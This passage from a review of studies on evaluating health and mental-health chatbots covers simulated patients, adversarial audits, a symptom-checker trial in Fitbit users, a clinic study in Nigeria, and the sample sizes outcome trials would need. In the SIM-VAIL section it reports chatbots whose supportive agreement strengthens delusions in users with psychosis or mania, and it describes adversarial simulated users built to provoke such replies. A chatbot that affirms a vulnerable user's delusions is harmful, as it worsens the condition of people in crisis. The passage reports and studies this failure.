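Four psychologists also scored 60 conversations. The judge agreed with individual psychologists 56% to 77% of the time about which of two chatbots had done better with the same patient. Pairs of psychologists agreed 53% to 76% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50%, though Pombal and colleagues call the judge's agreement strong. Averages over many conversations seem more dependable. When GPT-5 played the patient instead of Claude, 57 of the 66 pairs of chatbots stayed in the same order.

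The psychologists complained mainly that the simulated patients opened up quickly and accepted every suggestion. One said the patient model "often felt too easy to work with". Stricter instructions did not solve this because they made all the patients alike, for example by making each one answer in a single sentence. MindEval also leaves out patients in immediate danger, so a good score is weak evidence that a chatbot would handle a crisis well.

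### SIM-VAIL's adversarial users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with SIM-VAIL, in which simulated users try to provoke harmful replies. Each user combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six intentions, such as wanting help with a risky plan. The 30 users talked to each of the nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user decided that the chatbot had failed. A judge scored the replies for 13 kinds of risk, on scales from 1 to 10.

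The replies were most worrying when users had signs of psychosis or mania, and least worrying when they had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that much of the harm comes from ordinary supportiveness. Agreement may comfort most people but strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis.

Risk also rose as conversations went on. The stopping rule probably explains part of this, because a conversation that stops at a failure tends to end on its worst reply. A further experiment gives better evidence that one reply affects the next. When the team replaced a chatbot's first seriously worrying reply with a safer one, scores for worrying behaviour over the next five exchanges were about 0.4 points lower than in the unaltered conversation.

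Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for worrying behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. But Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. Weilnhammer and colleagues say this rules out favouritism because 1.90 is still the lowest score. They are comparing a score from GPT-5's audit with scores from Claude's. A fairer check would have GPT-5 audit all nine chatbots.

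Twenty-seven clinicians rated individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. They found 80% of the exchanges broadly plausible or genuine-sounding, and 1% clearly artificial.

SIM-VAIL's simulated users were looking for failures and most real users are not, so it is hard to accept Weilnhammer and colleagues' description of their results as a lower bound on the risk to users. SIM-VAIL is better suited to finding where chatbots fail and comparing versions than to estimating how often people come to harm. MindEval's agreeable patients, by contrast, may make the chatbots' work too easy.

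### How closely simulated patients resemble real ones

One way to make simulated patients more realistic is to base them on real conversations. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator sets a patient's medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

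The team then used five personas to test how well four models judged the urgency of 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. Changing how a patient communicated could significantly change the urgency a model assigned. This gives good reason to suspect that tests with articulate, cooperative patients make chatbots look more accurate than they are in use. The evidence is indirect, because a change in urgency can also correct a mistake. Most of the researchers work for Verily Health, and Matos and colleagues list its product, Verily Me, among the health assistants now on the market.

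Physicians can also check simulated patients against medical records. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 conversations with simulated patients who were sometimes deliberately vague or confused. They judged the patients' messages consistent with the records and plausible for a real patient.

But a set of simulated patients can be unrealistic even if each one is believable. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Two people with the same depression score may have different problems, one with sleep and the other with concentration. The simulated patients' answers to individual questions differed from the real people's, but the spread of total scores did not reveal this. A rater who reads one transcript at a time would probably miss it too. If simulated patients with the same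 score are too alike, a chatbot could do well with all of them and still fail real patients with less typical symptoms.

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated users predict how real ones will do. They replaced their participants with language models and ran 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real users. The simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for real users.

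The simulated users' results also poorly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard. The team compared the success rates of simulated and real users for each combination of chatbot and scenario. If simulated users did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing a course of action, and no better at naming a condition. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated users either all chose the right course or all chose a wrong one.

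Their prompt was fairly simple and the models date from 2024, so a simulator like the one Matos and colleagues built might do better. To find out, researchers would have to test the same chatbot with simulated and real patients and compare the results, because asking people whether a conversation looks real doesn't show whether the results would match.

### Asking patients what their doctor found

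In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the Google team randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before reaching a conclusion. In a survey two weeks later, the team asked users whether a doctor had made a diagnosis.

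The versions that asked more questions were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. A fixed set of standard medical questions did about as well as letting the chatbot choose its own. The gain from asking more questions fits with Bean and colleagues' study, where participants often left out details that the model needed. It also suggests a fairly easy improvement, since a developer can tell a chatbot to ask questions without training a new model.

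Breda and colleagues also asked clinicians to diagnose 517 of the patients from the chat transcripts. The chatbot was significantly more likely than the clinicians to include the reported diagnosis in its top five suggestions. But the clinicians could not examine the patients or ask them questions, so the result shows that the chatbot is better at diagnosing from a chatbot's transcript, not that it is better than a doctor in a clinic.

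Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis. They resembled the rest in age and gender, but people who see a doctor within two weeks may have clearer or more serious symptoms. Some already had a diagnosis when they began and might have mentioned it to the chatbot. The study also stops at the diagnosis, so it can't show whether people understood the suggestions or got better sooner.

### Better on paper, little different in the clinic

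Reviewers who read about a patient may value advice differently from a doctor who has met the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers with three years' training examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, covering diagnosis, tests and treatment. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it.

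A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual care. The physician then rated both of the health worker's plans, usually that evening or the next day, without being told which was which. Because of a software error, the order of the plans was not random in the first few weeks, so the ratings come from about 450 later visits.

The health workers said the model had helped them provide better care after 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The physicians saw much less benefit. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and this share was only 0.9 percentage points lower with the model's help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Missing diagnoses did not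 change, and the number of unhelpful tests rose by about a quarter.

The share of plans that physicians rated as extremely harmful fell by about one percentage point, from roughly 3%. The evidence for this is weak, but preventing a few extremely harmful plans might matter more than correcting many small errors.

Three academic doctors also reviewed the plans for 59 patients on paper, with two doctors rating each patient. The table compares their ratings with those of the physicians who had met the same 59 patients:

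| | Academic reviewers | Physicians who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in plans with any error** | −16 points | −4 points |
| **Change in plans that risk short-term harm** | −13 points | −5 points |
| **Change in plans that risk long-term harm** | −8 points | −7 points |
| **Original plan less harmful** | about 13% | about 41% |
| **Revised plan less harmful** | about 38% | about 34% |

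The academic reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, and the physicians did not. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because with only 59 patients the physicians' estimate for errors could be off by about 9 points either way, and the two groups nearly agreed on long-term harm. The team chose these patients because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different, so nobody knows whether the academic reviewers would have preferred the revised plans for the other 601 patients.

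Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The model often prompted health workers to treat it, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk. But the physicians had met the patients, and may have known that the extra treatment would not help with a patient's complaint or that the patient would not keep it up.

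For a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. After the model's comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming malaria before treating it, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

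They also added 15 tests for urinary tract infection and 27 for anaemia, and each group found one case. About 11% of screened patients had anaemia, so testing 27 patients at random should have found about three cases. The extra tests might still be worthwhile, since they cost around 50 cents each. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions did not change significantly.

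The study shows that reviewers can strongly prefer a set of plans that produces little measurable improvement in tests or treatment. It does not prove that the reviewers were wrong, because the physicians' judgement is also an imperfect standard. The physicians too failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. These reviewers also had the physician's notes and the test results, far more than most raters of chatbot answers see.

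The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Poor notes explain some of the unhelpful suggestions, but the model still made more than one per patient when the researchers gave it the physician's own record of the symptoms. GPT-5 classified the suggestions, which adds some uncertainty to the percentages.

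### The price of measuring outcomes

Even Abaluck and colleagues did not measure whether the model made patients healthier, because for ethical reasons no patient was treated according to its advice. Their harm ratings are based on what doctors expected to happen. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had used a language model in a live clinic, and both judged the quality of care by reviewing records. Google's study in a Boston clinic had no comparison group.

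An outcome trial would randomly assign patients to use a chatbot or to receive the usual care, then count events such as hospital admissions. It would capture everything a transcript leaves out, including advice that people misunderstood or ignored. The difficulty is the number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about:

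patients per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of the event in the two groups. If a chatbot cut the rate of serious harm from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, or 4,600 in total. For a cut from 0.2% to 0.1%, the total would be about 47,000.

The two Nigerian clinics enrolled roughly 40 patients a week. At that rate, enrolling 4,600 patients would take more than two years, and the developer would probably replace the model several times in that period. An app can recruit much faster, as the Fitbit study did, but its users are harder to follow up. Assuming it costs $100 to recruit and follow each patient, the smaller trial would cost $460,000 and the larger one $4.7 million.

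Developers can measure some results for much less. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the responses in under eight weeks. Doctors prepared the correct answers once and did not have to read each conversation. A developer could run a similar test before each major release by asking people, after the chat, what they would do next. If someone playing the man with the sore knee answered "take ibuprofen", the chatbot would have failed, even if its advice looked good in the transcript.

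This kind of test cannot show what happens to people who are actually ill, so a full trial makes more sense before a health service adopts a chatbot for a whole population or lets it prescribe without a doctor. The trial could also save money on later testing. If clinicians and LLM judges rated its conversations, researchers could check which ratings were higher for patients who did well. Developers would then have some evidence for using those ratings to test the next version, at least until the chatbot or its users changed substantially.
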